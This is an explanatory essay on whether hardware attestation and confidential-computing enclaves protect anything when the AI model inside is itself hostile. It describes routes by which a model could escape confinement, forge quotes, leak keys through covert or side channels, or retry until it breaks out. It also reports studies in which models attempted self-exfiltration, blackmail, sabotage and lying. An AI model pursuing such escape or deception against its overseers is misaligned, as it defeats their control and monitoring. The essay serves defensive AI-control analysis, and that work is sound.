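# Whether hardware attestation can hold when the attested AI system is the attacker

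## How hardware attestation works and whom it was built to keep out

Hardware attestation lets a computer chip sign a statement about the software it is running, so that someone who can't inspect the machine can decide whether to rely on it. It is one half of what the industry calls confidential computing. Encryption has long protected data on disks and network cables, but a processor normally has to decrypt data to compute on it, and whoever administers the machine can then usually read it from memory. Confidential computing moves the work into an enclave (also called a trusted execution environment), a hardware-isolated environment whose memory the administrator can't read. Attestation shows an outsider that the enclave is genuine and what code was loaded into it.

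AI developers want this partly to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that serves its model from rented servers would otherwise be giving the servers' owner a copy. The reference design in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, keeps the weights encrypted everywhere except inside an attested enclave. Another attraction is private inference, in which the company running a model can't read users' prompts. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) lists Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil as companies with such designs in production.

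Gloria Z, a fellow in a governance programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is interested in verification because any agreement to restrict dangerous AI needs a way to check compliance. A user's app already runs a check before it opens a private session. An auditor could run nearly the same check to confirm that every request passes through the required access controls, safety filters and logging, without reading anyone's chats.

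In all of these uses, the danger comes from outside the enclave. It is a separate question how much of the guarantee remains when the AI model inside is the attacker, and asking it properly takes some knowledge of how attestation works.

### One server and the roles around it

Suppose a developer has trained a language model and wants to serve it from a machine in a cloud company's data centre. The machine has an Intel or AMD processor and an NVIDIA GPU, the chip that does most of the arithmetic. The workload is the model, its inference software and any tools the model can use. It runs in a confidential virtual machine, an enclave big enough to hold a whole operating system. (Older enclaves, such as Intel's SGX enclaves, had little memory and needed purpose-built software, which made them a poor fit for AI.) The host is everything else: the hypervisor, which divides one physical machine into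 several virtual ones, the host's operating system, the boot firmware and the operator who controls them. The weights are stored encrypted, and the key that decrypts them is on a key server the developer controls.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the standard vocabulary for such a setup. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published it as RFC 9334. Its use cases include this one, in which a service releases a key for a machine-learning model once a device has passed attestation.

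| Role | Job | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The server, with its CPU enclave and GPU |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign | Intel or AMD, and NVIDIA |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements that count as acceptable | The developer for the virtual machine, NVIDIA for the GPU firmware |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence against a policy | An attestation service |
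| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | The key server |

One machine can hold several roles. The key server might verify the evidence itself, for instance, or send it to a verification service run by Intel or a cloud company.

Birkholz and colleagues also specify that a component normally doesn't make claims about itself, and much of the later argument depends on this rule. Instead, one layer of the machine measures the next before starting it, and the design must prevent the measured layer from misreporting its own state. There is always some part at the bottom, called the root of trust, that nothing measures. The only reason to trust it is that its manufacturer vouches for it.

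### From power-on to a signed quote

A measurement is a cryptographic hash of code and data. That is a short number which anyone can recompute from the same input, and which comes out completely different if a single bit of the input changes. As the machine boots, each stage hashes the next and folds the result into a special register:

*r*(new) = H( *r*(old) ‖ H(next component) )

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Software can extend such a register but can't set it to an arbitrary value, so the final value depends on all the components and their order.

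*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026), a review by a Google team working with Intel, describes how a virtual machine is built and measured under Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). The hypervisor builds the virtual machine, even though TDX is designed on the assumption that the hypervisor is hostile. It does so by making requests to the TDX module, a piece of Intel software that runs in a reserved region of memory the host cannot access. The module programs a memory-encryption key into the hardware, accepts the virtual machine's initial memory page by page, and extends the measurement with the contents of those pages. The virtual machine can run only after a final request closes the measurement. An operator can substitute a modified kernel during this process, but the measurement will then no longer match the one the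 developer expects.

That measurement covers only the state at launch, not what the program reads, downloads or writes afterwards, which in the running example includes the weights. The enclave image in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design is a generic loader that may serve many different models. It can't contain the developer's secrets, because the image isn't encrypted and anyone could reverse-engineer it. So the launch measurement identifies the loader but not the model. A developer who also wants to prove which model is running must have the loader hash the weights after decrypting them and add that hash to what the chip signs.

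Next comes the signature. The virtual machine asks for a local report on itself, and a small separate enclave (built, as it happens, with the older SGX technology) signs the report with the attestation key. The result is a quote. Schematically:

quote = ( *m*, *v*, *c*, *s* ), where *s* = Sign( attestation key; *m* ‖ *v* ‖ *c* )

Here *m* is the measurement, *v* is the version numbers of the platform's trusted components, and *c* is the challenge, a random number that the verifier has just generated. The challenge stops anyone from passing off an old quote as a new one. AMD's signed report has similar contents. Automata's *AMD SEV-SNP*, a vendor's explainer, lists the launch measurement, a security policy, the platform version and a field of data supplied by the caller. That last field holds the challenge and a public key (or its hash). The enclave has just generated the key pair, and the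 private key never leaves it. Because the signature covers the public key, a verifier knows that anything encrypted to it can be opened only inside the enclave that *m* describes.

A verifier can trust the signature because a chain of certificates links the attestation key to the chip maker's root certificate. Without that chain, the signature would show only that some key signed something.

### The GPU's own report

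None of this covers the GPU, where the weights will be most of the time. NVIDIA sells GPUs with their own confidential mode, but it requires a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, using either Intel TDX or AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). The version of SEV with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP) is preferable, since it also protects the integrity of memory.

NVIDIA has published little about the internals. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced the system together on an H100 GPU by instrumenting NVIDIA's open-source driver, intercepting traffic and reading patents. Sources conflict even on which internal engine performs attestation, with one named in an NVIDIA talk and another in the patents. In outline, their account is that the GPU boots through a chain of small internal processors, and each piece of firmware must carry a valid NVIDIA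 signature before it runs. The NVIDIA driver in the virtual machine then negotiates a shared secret with the GPU and uses it to derive the keys for all later traffic. The GPU can't access the virtual machine's private memory, so encrypted data passes through a staging area in ordinary memory, called a bounce buffer. A firewall on the GPU shuts out the host. When Gu and colleagues read the GPU's entire 16 MB register space in confidential mode, 99.78% of the fields returned zero, but 1,042 fields still returned something, for purposes NVIDIA hasn't documented.

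Then the GPU produces its report, which holds 64 measurement records. At manufacture NVIDIA burns a unique secret into each chip, and the GPU mixes this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the attestation key. A checking program retrieves the GPU's certificates, checks with an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them, downloads signed lists of the expected values and compares the records against these values one by one. If everything matches, the virtual machine can switch the GPU into a ready state and start computing on it.

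Gu and colleagues describe a procedure in which this checking program runs inside the confidential virtual machine. The virtual machine also holds the code and data unencrypted before they go to the GPU, and it has full privileges to configure the GPU. So the GPU's guarantee can't be stronger than the CPU enclave's, and an attacker who takes over the virtual machine has undermined both. A remote relying party can ask to see the GPU's report for itself. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, from Intel and NVIDIA, point out that this used to require two separate attestation services, and describe a joint service that checks both the CPU and the GPU.

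Large models need several GPUs at once. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a server with eight Hopper GPUs can assign them all to one confidential virtual machine, but the traffic between the GPUs is unencrypted. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts it.

### The check and the release of the key

With the quote in hand, the verifier has a short list of things to do:

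1. It follows the certificates from the attestation key up to the chip maker's root and confirms that the maker has revoked none of them.
2. It checks the signature on the quote, and that the challenge is the one it sent.
3. It compares the version numbers with the minimum that its policy allows.
4. It compares the measurement with the reference value, the measurement that somebody has told it to accept.
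5. It does the equivalent for the GPU, or accepts that the code in the virtual machine has done so.

If the policy is satisfied, the key server encrypts the weight key to the enclave's public key and sends it. The host carries all these messages because the enclave has no other route to the network, but the host handles only ciphertext. Inside the virtual machine, the loader decrypts the weight key, uses it to decrypt the weights, encrypts them again under the session keys it shares with the GPU, and passes them through the bounce buffer. Once the GPU has the weights, the model can answer prompts.

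This protocol works well for establishing a program's identity, but it doesn't establish that the program is any good. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* explains that attestation confirms that the expected software is running in the enclave but doesn't remove vulnerabilities in that software. Swidowski and colleagues hold that the customer must decide what to accept, even when an outside service does the checking.

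### What has to work, and what happens when it doesn't

The trusted computing base, or TCB, is every hardware, firmware and software part that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Vendors advertise a small one. The list for the running example is still long:

| Product | Vendor's parts in the TCB | What signs |
|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | CPU hardware and microcode, a configuration check at startup, two loaders, the TDX module, the quoting enclave | The quoting enclave, with a key that Intel's infrastructure certifies |
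| AMD SEV-SNP | CPU hardware, the AMD Secure Processor (a separate processor on the chip) and its firmware | A key that AMD calls the versioned chip endorsement key |
| NVIDIA confidential computing | The GPU, its internal security processors and their firmware, the NVIDIA driver, and the whole CPU enclave | A key derived from the GPU's fused secret and its firmware |

For the secrecy of weights and prompts, the list also includes everything inside the virtual machine, including the guest's kernel, the inference server and the libraries. An enclave that can run ordinary software has this drawback.

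The vendors' code also grows. Swidowski and colleagues counted 34,862 lines added to the TDX module between version 1.0 and version 1.5, largely to support moving a running virtual machine from one server to another. Outsiders can't examine all of the vendors' code. The startup check, which confirms among other things that the protected memory region is set up correctly, is closed source, and Swidowski's team didn't get to see its code even though Intel cooperated with them.

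The designers planned for flaws in these parts. Each component of the TDX trusted base has a security version number, which the quote includes. When someone finds a flaw, Intel fixes the component and raises its number. If the flaw is serious enough, Intel then carries out what it calls a TCB recovery, after which attestation reports a reduced level of security for machines still on the old version. The name of AMD's key reflects a similar idea, since the chip derives the key from its firmware versions and a chip-specific secret.

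TCB recovery prevents an operator from hiding that a machine is unpatched, but it has two limits. Somebody has to raise the minimum version in the verifier's policy, or unpatched machines will keep passing. Raising it also protects only later key releases. If the key server released the weight key to a flawed machine last month and an attacker took it, the attacker still has the key.

### The attacker the vendors had in mind

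The vendors' documents describe much the same main adversary, which is the host. For TDX, Swidowski and colleagues list the hypervisor, the operating system, the boot firmware, other virtual machines and all other software outside the enclave. For AMD, Powell (2022) writes in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* that a malicious cloud provider might run a hostile hypervisor, install hostile devices, misconfigure the platform, or start the customer's virtual machine from an altered image. The enclave is supposed to protect confidentiality and integrity against all of these threats.

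The hardware protections are not meant to guarantee that a virtual machine keeps running. A hypervisor can refuse to give it processor time, and encryption cannot prevent that, so Intel leaves availability out of the security objectives. Powell's slides state that the customer trusts the provider for availability. NVIDIA also excludes denial of service.

Vendors protect against only some physical attacks, and they draw the line in different places. Nertney and Mandakolathur promise protection against "basic" attacks, such as a probe that listens on the connection between CPU and GPU, but exclude "sophisticated" ones. Gu and colleagues give opening up the chip package to reach its internal wiring as an example of the excluded kind. When researchers reported an attack that needed access to a server's motherboard, AMD answered in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it planned no mitigation,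 because the attack fell outside its published threat model. Yet one of the main reasons for wanting enclaves is to protect models dangerous enough that states might try to steal them. By Pattern Labs and Anthropic's account, the research organisation RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for such models and asks that the enclave include protection against physical attacks.

Side channels, which leak secrets through routes such as timing, shared hardware state and power use, are treated similarly. The threat table in AMD's SEV-SNP white paper, as Rust Digger reproduces it, has rows for attackers who watch the processor's caches, track which memory pages a virtual machine touches, or read performance counters, and it marks none of them as covered. NVIDIA does switch off its GPU's performance counters in confidential mode. Google's review of TDX acknowledged the risk from leaks of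 memory access patterns but left them out of scope.

Vendors do not claim certainty even for the threats that are in scope. AMD (2020) warns at the start of its white paper that each description is a goal, not a guarantee. The Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry's joint body, aims only to make reading an enclave's contents take more effort than it is worth to the platform's operator.

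The workload appears in these documents almost entirely as the thing to protect. Other virtual machines, including confidential ones, count as attackers, but a customer's own enclave is on the customer's side. In its post on confidential AI factories, NVIDIA does say that an infrastructure provider can't assume a tenant's workload is benign, because it may carry malicious code or try to break through the host's security boundaries. Yet the four protections the post then lists all shield the workload from the host. To keep a virtual machine from harming the hypervisor, Nertney and Mandakolathur point to the traditional isolation methods that predate confidential computing.

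## What changes when the workload is the attacker

Suppose the language model on the rented server turns against the people who run it. Its training may have given it goals the developer didn't intend, or it may have read a document containing planted instructions. It is already inside the enclave, alongside the decrypted weights and the users' prompts, with whatever tools the developer gave it. Memory encryption protects the enclave from the cloud company but doesn't restrict what the model can do from inside. That requires confinement, which means stopping code inside a boundary from affecting or signalling to the outside.

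### Forgery, misbehaviour and escape

The claim that an AI system has "beaten attestation" could mean three things, and a fix for one does little against the others.

The attacker may have forged a quote for an enclave that doesn't exist, either by obtaining an attestation key or by inducing the genuine signer to sign something false. The signature is valid, so the key server releases the weight key. An attacker with a stolen attestation key can forge quotes for any number of such enclaves until the chip maker revokes it, so the damage isn't limited to the machine the key came from.

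Alternatively, the quote is true and the model misbehaves anyway. For example, the chip is genuine, the firmware is up to date, and the measurement matches, but the model plants a security hole in code that a user asked it to write. The hardware has not malfunctioned, so Intel has nothing to patch.

In an escape, the workload reads or changes something outside the enclave, such as the hypervisor's memory, another customer's data or part of the trusted computing base. The earlier quote is still true, because it only described what the machine had loaded. But if the escape reaches the component that signs quotes, the attacker can forge new ones.

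The verifier's checks can pass in all of these cases, at least until someone notices and revokes a key or raises the minimum version.

In an intermediate case, a model that can run commands might take over its virtual machine's operating system while remaining inside the enclave. The launch measurement would not change. Whoever requests a quote also fills in the data field that carries the enclave's public key, so the model could request a quote that contains its own key, and the chip would sign it. Everything in the quote would be accurate, but the relying party would wrongly infer that the developer's loader holds the matching private key.

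### What a measurement leaves open

Call the measured code *K* and the weights *W*, and suppose that the developer has been careful enough to have both hashes signed. The model's output at step *t* is something like

*y*(t) = f( *K*, *W*, *x*(1), …, *x*(t), *r* )

where the *x*'s are everything the model has read so far and *r* is the randomness that goes into choosing its words. The quote pins down *K* and *W*. It can't pin down the *x*'s, because most of them don't exist yet when the chip signs.

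This gap is fairly harmless for ordinary software. Barring bugs, a payroll program that receives odd inputs will still do payroll. But a language model's inputs determine much of the behavior that code determines in other software, so the same weights might translate a contract and later write malware. Quotes from both times would show the same measurement. If the model has a tool for running commands, its output can also be new code that nobody has measured. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists such tools among four faults that the company's testers repeatedly found in AI agents over six months. According to the post, anyone who can influence the agent's output may be able to run commands in its environment.

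*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in supercomputing centres, where an agent works on scientific data with a user's full credentials. An attacker who can write to shared storage hides instructions in a file, which the agent later reads and follows. The agent still passes authentication because its identity is genuine. The researchers' system, AEGIS, therefore also checks the agent's system calls against a profile of the files, network addresses and tools that the task calls for. These rules alone caught 75% of the attacks in the researchers' own test suite, and adding signatures of known attack patterns raised that to 100%. AEGIS assumes that the attacker doesn't start with administrator rights and doesn't compromise the verifier's signing keys. The program that collects the evidence runs on the same machine as the agent, so a capable agent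 would have an obvious reason to attack it.

Hardware attestation can also cover individual outputs. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which the enclave signs a statement linking the model's hash, its score on a safety audit, the user's prompt and the response. This rules out some forms of cheating, such as passing an audit with one model and serving another. But if the model is the adversary, it may have deliberately underperformed in the audit, a possibility the paper itself mentions, and the signed score can't show whether it did.

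Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, take a similar approach to guardrails, the filters that check an agent's inputs and outputs. Their enclave signs a statement that a particular open-source guardrail ran before the response went out. Verification caught all 210 simulated acts of tampering. However, one of the guardrails recognised only 54% of the unsafe examples in a test set, so a user could receive a harmful answer with valid proof that the guardrail had run. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the proof as evidence of safety. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for AI agents, makes the more general point that an enclave runs whatever code it receives, and that no log or attestation can verify that an agent's intent was legitimate.

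### The assumptions behind a valid quote

Someone who relies on a quote is relying on at least eight assumptions. What it takes to break each one depends on the attacker's position, meaning the access that the attack needs. An attacker may be inside the enclave, control the host, have physical access to the machine, or have influence over how somebody designs and makes its parts. (The last of these includes software, so a person who can alter a build server counts.)

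| Assumption | Attacker position that breaks it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| The system's behaviour follows from the measured code | Inside the enclave, or merely able to send the model input | Misbehaviour under a true quote |
| The workload can't reach the TCB through its interfaces | Inside the enclave | Escape |
| The attestation key doesn't leak | Control of the host or physical access; inside the enclave, if the workload shares leaky hardware with the signer | Forged quotes |
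| Firmware is authentic and current | Control of the host, or influence over the firmware's making | Escape or forged quotes |
| The verifier and its reference values are right | Control of the host or network, or influence over the verifier's software and policy | The relying party trusts the wrong code or the wrong machine |
| Signers and keyholders are honest | Influence over manufacture, through the people or servers that build and sign | A true quote for harmful code, or a key released without a proper check |
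| Nobody tampers physically | Physical access | Stolen secrets or forged quotes |
| The chip is as designed | Influence over design and manufacture | Any of the above |

A hostile workload starts in only one of these positions. In principle, it directly threatens the first two assumptions, and also the secrecy of the attestation key if the hardware leaks. Breaking the assumptions in the remaining rows requires access that the model doesn't have, so an analysis of one isolated machine could reasonably stop there.

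But a capable model may not stay where it started. An escape gives it some control of the host. If it writes software for its developer, it may influence the next enclave image, and if it talks to staff, it may persuade one of them to approve something. It could also have outside help from the cloud company or from a state with a laboratory for taking chips apart. So it is better to treat the table's eight entries as steps an attacker might combine than as separate dangers.

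Two of the assumptions can fail even when the chip works correctly. *Malware in the SGX supply chain* (Crăciun, Felber and colleagues, 2019) considers a developer that builds its enclave code on one server and signs it on another. Simple malware acting between the two steps practically nullified SGX's integrity protection, because the developer then signed code it had never meant to release. Crăciun and colleagues tried two fixes, one built on SGX itself and one on a blockchain, and found the overhead of each acceptable.

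The other example concerns the verifier's side. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of binding attestation evidence to a network connection. None stopped an attacker from diverting the connection so that a client checks a legitimate server and then encrypts its data to a compromised one. The affected systems included the one Meta built for WhatsApp.

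### Lampson's confinement problem

People worried about hostile workloads decades before anyone built an enclave. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs a program, or service, written by someone else. Even if the customer strictly limits what the service can read, it may "not perform as advertised", or it may leak the customer's data to the service's owner. Lampson saw no general technical solution to the first problem short of certifying the program. The customer at least has the wrong outputs as evidence, he pointed out, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign.

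He lists increasingly devious ways a service might leak data. It might save the data in a file that the service's owner can open, or encode the data in the bill. It might also vary how hard it works the computer, so that another program can read the message from changes in the machine's speed. This last method uses a covert channel, a path not meant for communication that a confined program deliberately uses to send information out.

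Lampson then gave rules for blocking them:

- A confined program must keep no memory from one call to the next.
- Any program it calls must be either confined too or trusted.
- The caller must determine everything that the program puts into its permitted outputs and its covert channels.
- The supervisor (roughly, the operating system) must enforce this for the covert channels, for instance by slowing the program down.

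If full enforcement costs too much, he suggested settling for a limit on how fast data can leak.

The rule about memory is feasible for a language model in an enclave, and Schnabl and colleagues follow something close to it by giving each user session a fresh enclave with empty memory. The rule about permitted outputs isn't feasible, because the model's answer is a permitted output, and a customer who could specify it in advance wouldn't need the model. Lampson thought that a suitably restricted bill might leak a few bits, or tens of bits. A page of text can carry thousands, enough to hold a typical 256-bit encryption key.

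The supervisor is also a problem. Lampson needed one that the customer trusts and that controls how the program uses the machine, but confidential computing splits that role. The hypervisor still allocates the machine's resources, but the enclave's owner treats it as an adversary. The owner does trust Intel's TDX module, but its main job is to protect the enclave from the host. Enclaves mainly address the half of the problem that Lampson mentions but sets aside, which is protecting a proprietary service from its customer.

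### Malware inside the enclave

Schwarz, Weiser and Gruss (2019), in *Practical Enclave Malware with Intel SGX*, tested what happens when the program inside an enclave is hostile. Intel's threat model for SGX assumed a fully trusted enclave on an untrusted host. Many experts weren't much worried about a hostile enclave, because an enclave can't make requests to the operating system directly. It has to go through the ordinary application that loaded it, and that application seemed likely to limit the harm.

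The experiment put a malicious enclave inside a benign application that had no known bugs and used several standard defences against memory attacks. The researchers gave the enclave the narrowest interface they could, but it still took control of the application and acted in its name, in 20.8 seconds on average. The attack required no flaw in the SGX hardware, and the attacker only needed to be inside the enclave. The assumption that the interface confined the enclave was wrong, because SGX stops the application from reading the enclave's memory but gives the enclave access to all of the application's.

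That result doesn't carry over directly to the server with the language model, because a confidential virtual machine doesn't share an address space with the hypervisor in this way. A model inside one would have to find another way out.

Schwarz and colleagues' point about hiding does carry over. An enclave can start as a harmless-looking loader and decrypt its real contents later, and then nobody outside can examine them. Intel's approval process didn't prevent this, because Intel approved developers' signing keys rather than inspecting each enclave. AI developers load their weights the same way, for good reasons. Researchers had proposed analysing an enclave before loading it or watching its inputs and outputs, but Schwarz and colleagues thought these defences were too immature to use.

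### The operator as a guard

When the workload itself may be the attacker, the host operator's control over it becomes useful. All of the enclave's network traffic passes through the host, so the operator can block most destinations and cap the amount of data that leaves. The operator can also keep other customers off the machine. Because vendors don't guarantee availability, the operator can stop the virtual machine altogether, which gives a developer worried about its own model a way to shut it down.

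These controls have the advantage of being outside the model. NVIDIA's testers found that manipulation routinely defeated both prompt instructions and other models acting as judges. They recommend controls that the model can't bypass through persuasion, including blocking network access by default.

The operator can't see inside the enclave it has to guard. It can count the bytes that leave, but it can't read them. A cap on outgoing data might well stop a model from sending out its own weights, which are enormous, but it would hardly slow the theft of a key, which is small.

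Some designs deliberately make inspection harder still. In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out that the administrator of a cluster of machines can often open a command session inside a confidential virtual machine as a privileged user. They consider this a security hole and close it by releasing secrets only to the attested application and disabling memory dumps. These measures make sense against an administrator who wants to steal data, but they also take away two of the obvious tools for an administrator investigating a misbehaving model.

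A cloud company may want to contain a dangerous model and still employ someone who would like to copy it, so the developer has to defend against the host as well as the workload. The hardest case is when the host and the workload work together, because the host can then listen for any signals the workload sends.

### What recent designs assume about the model

Several research groups have recently designed enclaves specifically for AI, and their threat models show how far each has taken the reversal. One of the more ambitious comes from Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, whose system, Omega, runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine. The table compares it with the other designs in this section. (AEGIS isn't an enclave, but it belongs in the comparison because it starts from an agent that has gone wrong.)

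| Design | Main adversary | Treatment of the model or agent | What it excludes or takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits (Schnabl and colleagues) | Anyone on the network, or with privileged or physical access | Runs it in a sandbox, in case it carries malicious code | Denial of service; trusts the hardware vendor |
| Omega (Bodea and colleagues) | Whoever controls the cloud infrastructure | Runs it at the lowest privilege level and checks its actions against a policy | Later compromise of a validated component; physical, side-channel and denial-of-service attacks |
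| Proof-of-Guardrail (Jin and colleagues) | A developer who skips or alters the guardrail | Loads it after the measurement and filters what it produces | Leaves jailbreaks and flaws in the measured program as open risks; trusts the cloud provider |
| ENCLAVEX (Schambach and colleagues) | The host and the cluster's administrator | Protects it | Side-channel and denial-of-service attacks |
| AEGIS (Li and colleagues) | An outsider who hijacks an agent | Watches its system calls | Compromise of the verifier, the scheduler or the signing keys |

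Of the four enclave designs, only ENCLAVEX leaves the workload entirely on the protected side. The other three each put some barrier around the model. None of them treats a capable model trying to break the barrier as its main adversary. Jin and colleagues come close when they warn that an agent able to run commands inside the enclave could bypass the guardrail. They suggest loading only text that can't execute, which would work for a chatbot's instructions but not for an agent whose purpose is to run code.

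Bodea and colleagues assume that a component, once validated, behaves according to its measurement. This is reasonable for a small program with a clear specification. It's hard to say what the assumption means for a language model, because the measurement is only a hash of the weights, and any output those weights can produce is consistent with that hash. Omega's policy checks reduce the damage a hijacked agent can do, since it still needs permission for each outside action. The assumption matters most for the privileged software that does the checking, which a hostile agent would have strong reason to attack.

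Excluding side channels is also a more serious omission when the workload is the attacker. A malicious host might use them to spy on the enclave, whereas a malicious workload might use the same shared hardware to spy on its neighbours or signal to an accomplice. Schambach and colleagues put side channels out of scope, though they describe partial defences against a malicious host. Schnabl and colleagues assume the adversary can use side channels, but their security argument relies on isolation and memory encryption, and neither stops a program from deliberately leaking data.

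### Models as insiders

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that governments should handle AI models as they handle staff with security clearances. They define an insider as someone who has authorised access to valuable things and does harm with it, on purpose or not. AI models now have such access, including on classified American networks, and in research settings they have engaged in blackmail and sabotage, attempted to copy their own weights, and lied about what they had done. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that the risk is "functionally indistinguishable" from the human one, and they recommend adversarial testing and continuous monitoring. Because their definition doesn't require malice, governments can take precautions without first settling whether a model really wants anything.

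Martin and Mercer (2025) reach a similar view in *I'm Sorry Dave*, drawing on the study of personnel security. They define an insider as someone trusted with access who breaks that trust in a way that could do damage, and they find that the definition fits an AI system equally well. Insiders are dangerous partly because they understand the organisation and its security. A model that has read its developer's code and documentation may well understand them too.

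The comparison has limits, and both papers discuss some of them. Pistillo and colleagues caution that a model's behavior in a contrived test may not carry over to deployment. Martin and Mercer discuss a model that made an illegal trade on an inside tip and hid its reasons from its manager. They doubt that this was deceit in the human sense. Most employees would see that defying management could get them fired, but Martin and Mercer doubt that this is obvious to a language model. If they are right, deterrence, which matters a lot in managing people, may have little effect on models. They also concede that the evidence for personnel security is itself thin.

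A model in an enclave is an insider in its own virtual machine, where it has legitimate access to prompts and tools, but an outsider to the firmware and the attestation key, which nobody has authorised it to touch. The insider argument is therefore a reason to worry about misbehaviour while the attestation quote is true, but it is much less relevant to whether a model could forge a quote or escape. The main remedy available, continuous monitoring, is also in tension with confidential computing, because an enclave prevents the operator from monitoring what happens inside. The monitor has to run in the enclave with the model or rely on what crosses the boundary.

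Some evidence comes from outside contrived scenarios. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their agents had crossed the boundaries of security tests, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and ITPro's *The OpenAI and Anthropic containment breaches are a bit spooky* recount. ITPro attributes the breaches to a flaw in ordinary software and a misconfiguration, not to a forged quote or a broken enclave. It's unclear whether either case involved an attested enclave, so the incidents are better evidence of what agents will attempt than of how well attestation holds.

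### Persistence and detection

An AI system can also keep trying for longer than most people would. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt at breaking out succeeds. If the attempts are independent and nobody interferes, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A barrier that stops 99 out of 100 attempts would therefore probably fail against an attacker who can try 300 times without penalty.

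Now suppose that the defender notices each failed attempt with probability *d*, and that noticing ends the attack. The attacker gets another try only if the last one failed and went unnoticed, which has probability *q* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Adding up the chances of succeeding on the first try, the second and so on gives

*p* (1 + *q* + *q*² + … + *q*ⁿ⁻¹) = *p* (1 − *q*ⁿ) / (1 − *q*)

With *d* = 50%, *q* is 0.495 and the total is about 0.01 / 0.505, or 2%. The attack ends after about two attempts on average. The barrier is as strong as before, and the total differs only because the attacker can no longer retry without risk.

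| Chance of detecting each failure | Overall chance of success in up to 300 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |

Even poor detection helps a lot. These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody has measured *p* or *d* for an AI system in an attested enclave, and they depend heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. If the 1% reflects doubt about whether any flaw exists, repeating the same attempt 300 times still has a 1% chance of success overall. If the attacker learns from its failures, *p* rises over time.

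The value of *d* also depends on the kind of attempt. The host can see a crashed virtual machine or a blocked connection, but it could not see the probing in Schwarz and colleagues' experiment, because that raised no errors in the operating system and left no trace in the processor's performance counters. The first row of the table applies to attempts like that.

Detection must also end the whole attack, because a developer may be running hundreds of copies of the same model. If 300 copies each attack independently with a 2% chance of success, and the defender shuts down only the copies it catches, the chance that at least one gets out is more than 99%.

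## Leaks and induced faults through hardware the workload shares

A workload can attack the machine it runs on without making a forbidden request. The processor keeps each program's memory private, but even when that memory is encrypted, programs still share the circuits that fetch memory, predict upcoming instructions and draw power. A program can learn something about other programs on the same hardware by timing its own memory accesses, and to the host it looks like any other program.

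The cache is a small, fast store for recently used memory, and programs share its limited space. When a neighbour loads something, it pushes out some of the attacker's data, and the attacker's next read of that data takes longer. If the neighbour's choice of what to load depended on a secret, the delay reveals information about the secret.

The branch predictor keeps a record of how earlier decisions in a program turned out so the processor can guess the next one. Programs can share this record too. *A Survey of Published Attacks on Intel SGX* (2020) describes Branch Shadowing, an attack that used one part of the predictor to reveal an enclave's path through its code in fine detail. Another attack, BranchScope, used a different part, so defending the first part didn't stop it.

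Memory chips pack their cells so tightly that heavy use of one row can drain charge from the rows beside it. Workloads on the same chip also share power, and the chip's power draw depends on what it is computing. If the chip slows down to stay within its power limit, the change in timing can reveal something about the computation. Software that can lower the supply voltage may also cause errors in a neighbouring workload's calculations.

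Many of the worst leaks combine the predictor and the cache. When a program's next step depends on a value that hasn't arrived from memory, the processor guesses the step and works ahead. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but traces of the work stay in the cache. In *Spectre Attacks*, Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) showed that an attacker can exploit this to make a victim's own code run briefly past a safety check and access memory it shouldn't. They found the weakness in processors from Intel, AMD and ARM.

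A hostile workload could use shared hardware in several ways:

| | What the workload does | Whose help it needs | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side channel | Reads a secret that another component leaks by accident | Nobody's | The secrecy of the TCB or of a neighbour |
| Covert channel | Signals out something it already knows | A receiver's, such as the host or another virtual machine | Confinement |
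| Induced fault | Changes bits that belong to someone else | Nobody's | The integrity of the TCB or of a neighbour |

### A guest that could read the TDX module's memory

Google's review found a flaw in Intel's TDX module (CVE-2025-27572) that could let a malicious guest read the module's memory. This comes close to the case of a model attacking the software its own enclave relies on.

When the guest's kernel reads or changes certain processor settings, the module handles the request, first checking that the requested setting is within the permitted range. Swidowski and colleagues found that the processor could predict that this check would pass and start processing an out-of-range request before the check finished. The module would then briefly act on one bit of memory that the guest wasn't allowed to read, leaving a trace in the cache. By repeating this, the guest could potentially read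 the module's memory one bit at a time.

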